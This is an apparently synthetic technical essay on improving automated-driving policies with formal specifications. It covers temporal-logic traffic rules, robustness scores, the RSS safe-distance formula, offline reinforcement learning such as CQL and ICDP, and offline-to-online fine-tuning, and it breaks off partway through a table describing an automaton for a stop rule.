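# Improving a driving policy during operation with formal specifications

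## Driving policies, formal specifications and three meanings of "online"

A driving policy is the part of an automated vehicle that turns what the vehicle observes into a driving action or a planned path. It is usually a neural network trained on recorded human driving, simulated driving, or both. Training can continue after the vehicle is in use, because driving keeps producing data, some of it from situations missing from the original training set. The data alone do not determine which changes to the network are improvements. A formal specification can help because it is a requirement written in a logic with exact meaning, so a program can decide whether a given drive satisfied it. For example, to turn "keep a safe distance from the car in front" into a formal specification, someone has to define which distance is safe at which speeds and how long the car must keep it.

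The idea combines reinforcement learning, which studies how an agent can learn behaviour from numerical rewards, with formal methods, a branch of computer science that provides ways to state what a system must do and check that it does it. A serious alternative is to train the policy on a stored dataset, using a reward fixed beforehand, and then leave it unchanged while it is in service. Both approaches use the same mathematics to describe driving.

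### Driving as a decision problem

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) used one for a left turn at a junction without traffic lights, with one other car and one pedestrian nearby. A state in their model contains the lane, position along the lane, speed and intended route of each of the three road users. They assume that the car can observe the others' routes perfectly, which is optimistic. The actions are accelerations of −4, −2, 0 and 2 m/s². A transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. For instance, the pedestrian walks at 1 m/s plus a random variation of −1, 0 or 1 m/s, so the same action from the same state can lead to different next states. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each step.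 "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action.

A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. Running it produces a sequence of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and the return is their discounted sum, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Since traffic is random, the same policy earns different returns on different days. Its value is the average:

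$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big].$$

Many learning algorithms work with a close relative, the Q function, which gives the value of taking action $a$ first and behaving well afterwards. For the best possible Q function, written $Q^*$, the Bellman equation ties each value to the values one step later:

$$Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{b}Q^*(s',b).$$

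The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best follow-up action $b$, averaged over the states $s'$ the car may reach next. The best policy picks the action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state. A reinforcement learning algorithm is not given $T$ or $R$ at the start, so it has to estimate what it needs from experience.

The best policy can depend on the size of the collision penalty, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a completed turn earns 1, a collision incurs a penalty, and $\gamma$ is 0.95 per step. Waiting for the other car to clear always completes the turn at step 20, so it is worth $0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$. Going at once completes the turn at step 10 with probability 0.98 and ends in a collision at step 5 with probability 0.02. If the penalty is 10, going at once is worth about 0.43 and the best policy goes. If the penalty is 20,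 going at once is worth about 0.28 and the best policy waits. The switch comes at a penalty of roughly 15, a number with no basis in traffic law. Bouton and colleagues describe earlier work on urban driving in which researchers varied the collision penalty, ran simulations, and picked a setting whose collision rate and travel time they could accept.

### Two traffic rules in temporal logic

A temporal logic is another way to state the requirement. Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false in each state, such as "the car is in the junction". It joins them with "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$) and "or" ($\vee$), and adds operators over time. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives these operators informal readings: $\mathsf X\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true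 at the next step, $\mathsf G\varphi$ that it is always true, $\mathsf F\varphi$ that it is eventually true, and $\psi\,\mathsf U\,\varphi$ that $\psi$ stays true until $\varphi$ eventually becomes true.

"Do not enter the junction until stopped" then becomes

$$\neg\,\text{in junction}\;\;\mathsf U\;\;\text{stopped at line}.$$

A drive that approaches, stops at the line and then crosses satisfies the formula, and a drive that rolls straight through violates it. A drive that turns into a driveway fifty metres before the junction also violates it, because "until" requires the stop to happen at some point. This result is unintended, and adding the alternative $\vee\;\mathsf G\,\neg\,\text{in junction}$ fixes it for cars that never enter the junction. Such small mismatches are common when people translate rules into logic, and they are easy to miss because the formula reads so much like the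 sentence.

A legal rule also contains more than its formula captures. Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code, one of the examples in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021), tells drivers to stop behind the line at a "Stop" sign and then wait for a safe gap in the traffic. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) splits such rules into a premise about the situation and a conclusion about what the car must do. It also separates writing the formula from interpreting its predicates, the basic statements about the scene. The logic takes the predicates as given, so an error in one can make the verdict wrong.

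Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, carry the stop-sign rule through to working thresholds, using German traffic regulations, court decisions and the advice of lawyers. Slightly simplified, their rule is

$$\mathsf G\big(\text{passing line}\wedge\text{stop sign}\wedge\neg\,\text{traffic light}\;\Rightarrow\;\mathsf O\,\mathsf G_{[0,3]}(\text{line in front}\wedge\text{standstill})\big),$$

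where $\mathsf O$ means "at least once in the past". Whenever the car passes the line, there must have been an earlier stretch of 3 seconds in which it stood in front of the line. "Standstill" means a speed within 0.1 m/s of zero, and "in front" means that the line lies ahead and less than 1 m away. On recorded traffic from two German intersections, about 90% of vehicles complied. That figure flatters the drivers, because most of the recorded vehicles never passed a stop sign, and a rule of the form "if A then B" counts as satisfied whenever A is false. The drivers who failed mostly rolled over the line at low speed, or stopped on it or just past it.

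The subscript $[0,3]$ takes the formula outside LTL and into metric temporal logic (MTL), which adds time intervals to the LTL operators. Maierhofer and colleagues chose MTL because, they say, LTL cannot model a duration. That claim is slightly too strong when the time step is fixed. LTL can then express "stopped for two steps" as $a\wedge\mathsf X a$, and chaining thirty copies would cover three seconds at ten steps per second, though the formula would be hard to read.

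Rules like this one also complicate the definition of a policy, because the right action can depend on what the car did earlier. A car creeping forward at 0.5 m/s just before the line may be about to stop, or may have pulled away after a proper stop, and a state that holds only positions and speeds does not distinguish the two. Yang and colleagues note that the best policy for an LTL objective depends in general on the whole history of states and actions, unlike the best policy for a discounted reward. For the stop sign, it is enough to add one bit to the state that records whether the car has already made its stop.

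LTL formulas refer to infinite sequences of states, but a monitor, the program that evaluates a specification on a drive, has only a finite sequence to check. It can report a violation of "always" at the first bad step, but no finite drive can prove that the condition will hold forever. Conversely, a finite drive can show that an "eventually" condition has been met, but not that it never will be. Time limits remove this difficulty, since "within the next 3 seconds" has a definite answer after 3 seconds.

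### Robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) has such time limits, and it replaces true-or-false propositions with inequalities over measured quantities. Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give a compact grammar:

$$\varphi ::= v\ge\epsilon \;\mid\; \neg\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2 \;\mid\; \mathsf F_{[a,b]}\varphi \;\mid\; \mathsf G_{[a,b]}\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi_1\mathsf U_{[a,b]}\varphi_2 .$$

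The rule "always keep a safe distance" over a drive of length $H$ is the formula $\mathsf G_{[0,H]}(d-d_{\min}\ge 0)$, where $d$ is the gap to the car ahead and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest safe gap at the current speeds.

Because the predicates are inequalities, each has a margin, and the margins combine into a single number for the whole formula. This is the robustness $\rho$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(v\ge\epsilon,\,t)&=v(t)-\epsilon\\
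\rho(\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2,\,t)&=\min\big(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,t)\big)\\
\rho(\mathsf G_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,t)&=\min_{t'\in[a,b]}\rho(\varphi,\,t+t')\\
\rho(\mathsf F_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,t)&=\max_{t'\in[a,b]}\rho(\varphi,\,t+t')
\end{aligned}$$

The robustness of an "and" is the lower of its two parts' scores. "Always" is an "and" over time, so it takes the lowest score at any moment, and "eventually" is an "or" over time, so it takes the highest. "Not" flips the sign. For each moment at which the second condition might take over, "until" finds the lowest score among the second condition at that moment and the first condition up to then, and it keeps the highest of these results. Robustness is also sound. A positive value implies that the drive satisfies the formula and a negative value implies that it violates it, as *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal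 Logic* (2019) states in a theorem, but a value of zero implies neither.

The "and" rule can compare quantities in different units. If one rewrites the German stop condition in STL, its robustness at any moment is the smaller of two margins, 0.1 m/s minus the speed and 1 m minus the distance to the line. A car moving at 0.4 m/s half a metre from the line scores $\min(-0.3,\,0.5)=-0.3$. A car stopped exactly at the line scores 0.1, the highest possible score. The size of a robustness value therefore means little until someone has scaled the predicates against each other.

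### The safe distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The second rule still needs a value for $d_{\min}$. The best-known proposal comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, written at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical reading of the "duty of care" in tort law. For two cars in one lane it considers a bad case with limits. The lead car, at speed $v_f$, brakes at up to $b_f$. The rear car, at speed $v_r$, takes a response time $\tau$ to react, during which it may even accelerate at up to $a$, and from then on it brakes at $b_r$ or harder until it stands still. The gap is safe if the cars do not touch:

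$$d_{\min}=\Big[\,v_r\tau+\tfrac12 a\tau^2+\frac{(v_r+a\tau)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\Big]_+ .$$

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before reacting, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the lead car's braking distance. The brackets with the plus sign replace a negative result with zero. Comparing stopping distances is enough because, when the rear car brakes less hard than the lead car, the gap is smallest either at the start or once both have stopped.

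With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration up to 2 m/s², own braking of at least 4 m/s² and lead braking of at most 8 m/s², the terms are 10, 0.25, 55.125 and 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 40.375 m, or about 40.4 m. (Some older sources and code may give 40.6 m. Braun (2018), in *Minimum safe distance*, corrected an early version of the formula that was too long by $\tfrac12 a\tau^2$, and credited Thusitha Parakrama with finding the slip.)

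Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s in each of four snapshots of a drive. The gap between them changes across the snapshots, so their speeds must have varied slightly in between.

| Snapshot | Gap (m) | Margin over 40.4 m (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 42 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 39 | −1.4 |
| 4 | 41 | 0.6 |

The robustness of "always keep a safe distance" is the smallest margin, −1.4 m, so the drive violates the rule by 1.4 m. The robustness of "eventually at a safe distance" is the largest margin, 4.6 m, but this rule is of no practical interest alone. Nested operators are more useful. For example, "whenever the gap is too short, restore it by the next snapshot" places an "eventually" over two neighbouring snapshots inside an "always". The largest margins in the three neighbouring pairs are 4.6 m, 1.6 m and 0.6 m. The rule's robustness is the smallest of these, 0.6 m, so the same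 drive satisfies it.

The relaxed rule is closer to what RSS requires of a driver. In RSS, a gap below $d_{\min}$ is a "dangerous situation", and the driver must respond properly by accelerating by no more than $a$ during the response time, then braking by at least $b_r$ for as long as the danger lasts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that does this never hits the car ahead from behind, provided that the lead car brakes no harder than $b_f$ and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later applied formal verification to the longitudinal rules. Under RSS, a robustness of −1.4 m means that the safety margin was lost, but whether the driver was at fault depends on how they respond over the next second or two.

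The result also depends on the parameters. If the lead car is assumed to be able to stop instantly, the required gap in the example rises to 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that such a setting would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the values. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, uses a formula without the acceleration term. With the numbers above, it requires 35 m, and the third snapshot passes with 4 m to spare. The paper itself assumes much harder braking (10 m/s² for the rear car, 10.5 m/s² for the lead) and a reaction time of 0.3 s, which reduces the required gap at 20 m/s to about 7 m. Even so, fewer than 65% of the vehicles in its German motorway recordings complied, although the rule allows a driver 3 seconds to recover after another car cuts in.

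A drive can be scored by its worst moment or by the sum of its shortfalls, and the two methods can rank drives differently. If one drive falls short of the safe distance once, by 1.4 m, and another falls short four times, by 0.5 m each, the second is better by the worst moment (0.5 against 1.4) but worse by the sum (2.0 against 1.4). *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 19 formalized driving objectives, therefore offers both versions for its clearance rules. It also addresses the problem that a plain margin can stop growing when it should continue. The area of the car outside the drivable surface stops increasing once the whole car has left the road, so the benchmark adds a term for the distance. These choices don't affect a monitor that only reports pass or fail, but they matter a good deal when a learning algorithm optimizes the score.

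### Four uses of a specification

A specification can be used to improve a policy in four ways. First, it can be part of the reward $R$, either as the robustness or as a penalty for each violation. Second, it can limit the actions allowed. Bouton and colleagues compute the highest achievable probability of satisfying an LTL formula for each state and action, and let the policy choose only actions whose probability is above a threshold such as 0.99. A shield also limits actions, by blocking or replacing those that could lead to a violation. Third, it can be a source of corrections, where each replaced action becomes a training example for the network. Fourth, it can be a test that the vehicle applies to a proposed path before driving it, which need not change the network. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll,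 2025) groups existing work on lawful motion planning into methods that use rules as constraints on the path and methods that check finished plans at run time, neither of which requires learning.

### What "online" can mean

Online policy improvement means updating a policy from data that the policy itself gathers by driving, whereas offline reinforcement learning uses a stored dataset and no new interaction. Researchers use "online" for three different arrangements on the road and for a fourth that does not take place on a road.

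| Usage | When the policy changes | Source of the data | Possible checks before it drives again |
|---|---|---|---|
| During a drive | While the vehicle is moving | The drive in progress | Automatic checks, in a fraction of a second or a few seconds |
| Between drives | While the vehicle is parked | That vehicle's own earlier drives | Automatic tests, for example on recorded scenes |
| Between software releases | When the manufacturer ships a new version | Many vehicles running older versions | A full test programme with human review |
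| In a simulator | At any point in training | Simulated drives | Any, since no road user is at risk |

Updating during a drive is the most demanding case, because the changed network acts in real traffic almost at once, and a bad update can do harm before anyone notices it. Updating between drives allows some hours for checks, but each vehicle then ends up with its own policy, and testing one vehicle reveals little about the others. Updating between releases keeps a single policy for the whole fleet and leaves time to examine it. It also comes close to the rival view: if the manufacturer trains each new version on stored logs without fresh interaction, the training step is offline reinforcement learning, repeated every few months, and the only "online" element is that earlier versions of the policy collected the logs. Even with this slow cycle, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that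 if the case for a vehicle's safety rests on miles driven, those miles must be driven again after a change to even one line of its planning software.

The word "online" misleads most often when the learning happens in a simulator. In the reinforcement learning literature, an algorithm is online if it interacts with its environment as it learns, and that environment may well be a program. Bouton and colleagues list simulation, collected data and the real world as alternative ways for an agent to gain experience, and their own car is a point mass in a model of a junction. Yang and colleagues let the learner return to the initial state at any time, which is a standard assumption but isn't possible on a real street. "Online" can also describe monitoring. Maierhofer and colleagues use "online evaluation" of a traffic rule to mean checking the rule during the drive, without changing the policy.

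Success in a simulator shows that an update rule can raise the return or reduce violations when it can learn from many crashes and restarts. It is much weaker evidence that a car could run the same rule between two junctions or overnight in a garage. Any experiment described as online therefore needs a label stating which of the four arrangements it tested before it can be used as evidence for or against changing a policy in service.

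## The case for learning offline with a fixed reward

The best argument for training on stored drives and then freezing the policy is that it spares other people the risks of trial and error. An online algorithm often finds out that an action is bad by taking it, and in traffic some of the harm falls on people who never agreed to the experiment. Offline learning needs no such trials because every action in the dataset has already been taken.

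The dataset is also fixed, so people can audit it before the policy drives a car. They can count the recordings in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, remove data from drivers who tailgate, and retrain the policy to see what changes. Data that a policy gathers on the road are harder to audit because each update to the policy changes what it records.

Freezing the network also keeps a test result valid until the traffic around the vehicle changes, and lets an approval authority examine a fixed piece of software. How useful this is depends on the test. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that comparing a planned path with the path a human drove gives only limited evidence of safe driving. Closed-loop simulation is more informative because the simulated car has to continue from wherever its own actions have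 taken it. The manufacturer can test a frozen policy in as much closed-loop simulation as it can afford.

### How a policy learns from recorded drives

The simplest way to use recordings is behaviour cloning, which trains the network to output whatever the human driver did. Its errors accumulate because a car that drifts slightly from the human's line encounters scenes less like its training data, makes worse choices and drifts further. Cloning also copies the drivers' bad habits.

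Offline reinforcement learning adds a reward to each recorded step and learns a Q function, so it can prefer the better of two recorded behaviours. Each entry in the dataset $\mathcal D$ holds a state $s$, the action $a$ that the driver took, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The learner fits $Q(s,a)$ to the target

$$y=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\bar Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $\bar Q$ is a slightly older copy of the Q function and $a'$ is the action that the learned policy $\pi$ would take next.

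The difficulty is that $a'$ may be an action the recorded drivers never took. Suppose they follow lorries at 30 m and never at 5 m. The network still outputs a value for closing up to 5 m, but no recording corrects that value if it is wrong. The policy then favours the action with the highest estimate, which is often the one with the largest upward error. If ten unseen actions are each worth 1, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, the highest estimate averages about 1.77. The target $y$ carries this excess back to earlier states. An offline learner cannot correct the estimate as an online learner would, by closing up to 5 m and receiving a poor reward.

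This is the main form of distribution shift in offline learning: the policy comes to prefer actions that the people in the dataset did not take. The best-known remedy is conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. In one common form, the Q function minimizes

$$\alpha\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]}_{\text{policy's actions}}-\underbrace{\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)]}_{\text{recorded actions}}\Big)+\tfrac12\underbrace{\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]}_{\text{Bellman error}}.$$

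Minimizing the expression pushes the values of the policy's actions down and the values of recorded actions up, because the average over recorded actions has a minus sign. If the policy behaves exactly as the drivers did, the two averages cancel. The Bellman error keeps the values consistent with the recorded rewards, and the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it as an anchor for actions that the data contain. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pessimism.

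The effect is easiest to see when every state and action has its own table entry. With the target held constant, one update then gives

$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

where $\beta(a\mid s)$ is the share of recorded drivers who chose $a$ in state $s$. Suppose 2% of drivers overtook at some point, the policy would overtake half the time, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The value of overtaking falls by 2.4. The value of staying behind, which 98% of drivers chose, rises by about 0.05.

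Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough $\alpha$, the average Q value of the policy's actions is with high probability no higher than the policy's true value at every state in the dataset. The Q value of a single action can still be too high, as it was for staying behind. Their derivation assumes, for simplicity, that each action has some chance of appearing in the data at each state. The bound does not apply to states missing from the dataset, which the policy may later reach. It is also a bound on the return, so it accounts for collisions or red lights only to the extent that the reward does.

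Pessimism can also keep a policy too close to the demonstrations it learns from. In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025), CQL reproduced the demonstrated driving with a high success rate but earned no more reward than the mediocre controller that produced the demonstrations.

### Results on recorded driving

With better data, CQL can do far better than cloning. In *From Imitation to Optimization*, Guillen-Perez (2025) trained both with the same network architecture on about 200,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic. In closed-loop simulation of 1,000 unseen scenarios, CQL succeeded in 54.4% and collided in 4.1%, while the best cloned policy succeeded in 17.3% and collided in 31.1%. However, the cloned policy was a weak baseline, and CQL still failed in nearly half of the scenarios.

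A more recent method, *Beyond Policy Support* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026), starts from the argument that keeping the car's own path close to the data is not enough. Suppose drivers in the recordings often pull out in front of buses, but rarely unless the bus is slowing down. A penalty on unusual paths can fail to discourage the car from pulling out in front of a bus that keeps its speed, because the path itself is common in the data.

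Their method, Interaction-Constrained Drive Policy (ICDP), therefore measures the two kinds of departure separately. If $\tau_e$ is the recorded path of the car, $\hat\tau_e$ the policy's proposed path and $\tau_a$ the recorded motion of everyone else, the total loss of support in the data splits exactly into

$$\underbrace{\log\frac{p(\tau_e\mid s)}{p(\hat\tau_e\mid s)}}_{\text{unusual path}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p(\tau_a\mid s,\tau_e)}{p(\tau_a\mid s,\hat\tau_e)}}_{\text{unusual combination}}.$$

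Estimating these probabilities directly would be impractical, so Selim and colleagues train two classifiers to distinguish recorded examples from the policy's proposals. One classifier receives only the car's path, and the other also receives the surrounding traffic. The difference between their scores isolates the effect of combining that path with that traffic. The training then raises the estimated return while penalizing both kinds of departure, without predicting how the bus would have responded to a different manoeuvre.

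The training data are 744,832 short segments from nuPlan, a dataset of recorded city driving, and cover 62 types of scenario. Each segment includes a planned path of 3.2 seconds. The reward at step $h$ is

$$r_h=p_h\prod_k f_h^k-c_h^{\text{area}}-c_h^{\text{ttc}},$$

where $p_h$ is progress along the route. The factors $f_h^k$ reduce it for leaving the drivable area, poor lane position, wrong direction, speeding, short time to collision and discomfort. The two subtracted terms penalize near-critical cases of leaving the road or colliding. An actual collision, or a departure from the road of more than 0.5 m, replaces the whole segment's return with −5 and removes all credit for what would have followed.

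Selim and colleagues compared ICDP with cloning and with offline reinforcement learning without the interaction penalty, using the same network and data. The table gives the three methods' nuPlan scores out of 100 in simulations where other road users react to the car.

| Test set | Cloning | Offline RL | ICDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation scenarios | 82.4 | 83.4 | 84.3 |
| Hard scenarios | 68.2 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
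| Random scenarios | 82.7 | 83.0 | 86.3 |

These scores are averages over ten checkpoints. ICDP's scores varied between checkpoints by up to about 2 points (one standard deviation), so its 0.9-point lead over offline RL on the validation scenarios means little. The gains on the other two sets are more convincing. When other road users replay their recorded motion, offline RL without the penalty scores slightly higher than ICDP on the hard scenarios (78.8 against 78.3). On InterPlan, a set of difficult interactions, ICDP has the best overall score by less than a point, but it scores 51.8 when nudging around obstacles, against 73.0 for a rival planner. The team also ran the policy in a full-size truck on a snow-covered test track, including overtaking and following, but reports those trials only qualitatively.

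Together, these results suggest that a policy can improve on the drivers it learned from without trying anything new on the road, at least as measured by a chosen score in a simulator.

### What a fixed reward leaves out

The reward's weights decide how much rule-breaking a given amount of progress can buy. Guillen-Perez uses

$$R=\tanh\left(\frac{2\,r_{\text{route}}-5\,p_{\text{safety}}-3\,p_{\text{comfort}}}{10}\right),$$

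where the safety penalty grows once the time to collision with a vehicle ahead falls below 2.5 seconds. Before the final squashing, one unit of safety penalty cancels 2.5 units of route following, whether the car is outside a school or on an empty motorway. In ICDP, a factor for bad driving cannot fall below 0.1, so progress made while speeding still earns something unless another penalty outweighs it. Selim and colleagues chose this floor deliberately, to keep the incentive to move forward.

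The choice of terms in the reward matters as much as their weights. Guillen-Perez's policy receives the state of the traffic light and the distance to a stop sign as inputs, but the reward has no term for either. The policy may still stop at a red light because recorded drivers did and CQL favours recorded actions. The reward slightly discourages stopping, because forward speed earns points.

A total also doesn't show which rule the car broke. One example is the score in the CARLA Leaderboard, a simulator benchmark, though it is a test result and not a training reward. *End-to-end Methods for Autonomous Driving in Simulation* (Huang, 2021) describes the score for a route as the percentage completed, multiplied by 0.5 for each pedestrian hit and by 0.8 for each stop sign run. Running three stop signs therefore multiplies the score by $0.8^3\approx0.51$, almost the same penalty as hitting one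 pedestrian. A faultless drive that ends halfway scores 50, the same as a completed route with one pedestrian hit. Engineers can and should log each component separately, but a learner that receives only the total cannot tell these drives apart.

When a rule changes, someone has to score the old drives again and retrain the policy. Selim and colleagues store the return of each segment in the dataset, so a new speed rule would mean recomputing those returns and repeating up to 250,000 training updates. A program can easily rescore the drives if the recordings contain the quantities that the new rule needs. The harder problem is that the recorded drivers followed the old rule. If the law starts to require 2 m of clearance when passing a cyclist and most recorded drivers left 1 m, the lawful manoeuvre will be rare in the data. A method such as CQL may then lower the estimated value of the action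 that the new reward should encourage.

### Two choices that are easy to confuse

Offline learning with a fixed reward and online learning from a specification differ in where the data come from and in what turns those data into feedback. Developers can make these two choices separately, so all four combinations are possible.

| | Hand-set reward | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| **Stored data** | ICDP: trains on recorded nuPlan drives | The monitor of Maierhofer and colleagues: checks recorded traffic against formal rules, but trains no policy |
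| **Fresh data** | CaRL: trains in simulators with a simple reward | The method of Bouton and colleagues: learns in a simulated junction, using only actions that meet an LTL threshold |

Selim and colleagues cite the planner CaRL as evidence that a simple reward can work at scale when the learner can train in a simulator. Bouton and colleagues also use an ordinary reward to choose among the actions that their LTL formula allows. The monitor of Maierhofer and colleagues provides feedback without learning. To add learning, one could record each rule's robustness in the dataset as a reward and train a policy on it with CQL, without collecting new driving data.

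That possibility weakens the contrast between "reward" and "specification". Once an engineer translates a formula into a reward and starts training, that reward is fixed too. It may have a better legal basis than a hand-picked collision penalty, and it is easier to review, but combining several rules into one total still requires weights. Gaps in the stored data also still limit what the policy can learn.

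Using a specification during operation has other, more important advantages. New drives contain the current policy's mistakes, including those that no recorded driver made. If the monitor reports each rule separately, engineers can see that a policy stops correctly at signs but follows too closely in rain, and can collect data or adjust training for that fault alone. The car can also use a specification to check actions and paths before executing them, which it cannot do with a reward used only in training. However, a manufacturer could add that check to a frozen policy trained offline, so it is not an argument for online learning itself.

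### From offline to online training

The two approaches can also be combined by training a policy offline and then letting it continue to learn during operation. Selim and colleagues name online fine-tuning as the natural next step for ICDP, to cover interactions that the logs represent poorly. However, the policy's performance often falls before it rises once online learning begins.

In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) trace one cause to the pessimism that made offline learning work. CQL can push value estimates far below the policy's actual returns. Suppose braking for a queue is worth 10 but CQL estimates it at 2. During fine-tuning, the car tries a late swerve that is worth only 5. As the estimate for swerving moves towards 5, swerving looks better than braking, and the policy switches to the worse action. It recovers only after enough new experience has raised the estimate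 for braking.

Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) limits how far the values can sink. It replaces the bracket in the CQL objective with

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^\mu(s)\big)\big]-\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $V^\mu(s)$ is the value of a reference behaviour $\mu$, usually that of the recorded drivers. In simple cases the learner can estimate it by adding up the discounted rewards that followed $s$ in the recording. While $Q$ is above $V^\mu$, the conservative penalty pushes it down as before. Once $Q$ falls below $V^\mu$, the maximum no longer depends on $Q$, and this push stops.

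If the recorded drivers' return at the queue is 8, the value of braking should now stay at about 8 or above, so a swerve worth 5 no longer looks attractive. Another action worth 9 could still displace braking for a while, but the policy would then lose 1 instead of 5. Nakamoto and colleagues acknowledge that with neural networks they cannot guarantee this floor for every state and action, though in their experiments it held on average over the dataset.

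Cal-QL was tested on 11 simulated robot tasks, none of which involved driving. Fine-tuning raised its average score from 44 to 90 out of 100, and CQL's from 42 to 71. The difference was clearest when a robot hand had to turn a pen. On that task, CQL fell from 55 to 13 while Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. The floor helped most when the dataset was narrow, and made almost no difference when it covered a wide range of behaviour. Driving logs probably fall in between, because they cover many kinds of road but contain few examples of bad driving.

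Later studies qualify the result. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) found that how well Cal-QL learns offline depends strongly on dataset size. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that datasets with low coverage and few successes make value estimates more pessimistic, which hinders online learning. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that no method for moving from offline to online learning is best in all environments, and treats the choice of algorithm as a setting to tune. Such tuning is difficult for a vehicle in service because there is no separate set of roads to do it on.

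The drop may have another cause, which a floor does not remove. Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, point out that a learner may by chance greatly overestimate the value of states that the offline data never covered. A single exploratory action can lead to such a state, and the inflated value then raises the estimated value of that action. In simulated control tasks, they started several algorithms from near-optimal policies, including one algorithm that kept a frozen copy of the offline policy and one that penalized changes to it. Every algorithm lost performance in at least one of two environments. More cautious methods largely avoided the drop but learned slowly.

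One practical alternative is to let the policy drive for a short period before changing it. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) describes a method that collects 5,000 steps in memory with the frozen policy, then fine-tunes it without the old dataset. Filling the memory with 5,000 random steps from the old data instead worked less well. In a car, this warm-up would add no exploratory actions, but the later fine-tuning would.

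Wang and colleagues measure the drop by comparing the worst score during fine-tuning with the starting score, so a policy that falls from 90 to 45 has a degradation of 50% however quickly it recovers. This figure is more relevant than the average for a vehicle in traffic, where even a small drop may include a collision. SOAR-Flow, the method in *Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), therefore combines an extension of Cal-QL with a safety filter that checks each action before the vehicle executes it.

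## The case for using the specification as a reward

A hand-set reward depends on weights that nobody can check against the law. In Guillen-Perez's reward, for example, one unit of safety penalty cancels 2.5 units of route following, and it would be hard to explain why the figure should not be 2 or 4. Engineers know the rules of the road much better than they know what these weights should be. People who favour specifications conclude that engineers should write down the rules and let a program compute the reward from them.

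Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, make this case for robots in general. They argue that a weighted sum is ambiguous because its meaning changes with the weights. If so, a rising return may not indicate that the robot is doing its task better. They also argue that tuning the weights is expensive when every attempt needs a physical machine. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, argue that since someone has to program the reward anyway, the learning algorithm might as well be given its structure and use it to learn from fewer trials.

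### An automaton beside the vehicle

An LTL formula gives one verdict on a whole drive, while a learner needs a number at each step. The usual solution is to translate the formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads which propositions are true at each step and moves accordingly. The stop rule from the first section, with a second part added so that the car can't satisfy it by waiting at the line forever, is

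$$(\neg\,\text{in junction}\;\mathsf U\;\text{stopped at line})\;\wedge\;\mathsf F\,\text{junction cleared}.$$

Four states are enough for a car approaching one junction.

| State | Meaning | What moves the automaton on |
|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | Has not stopped yet | "Stopped at line" leads to $u_1$; "in junction" without a stop leads to $u_3$ |
| $u_1$ | Has stopped | "Junction cleared" leads to $u_2$ |
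| $u_2$ | Task complete | Nothing |
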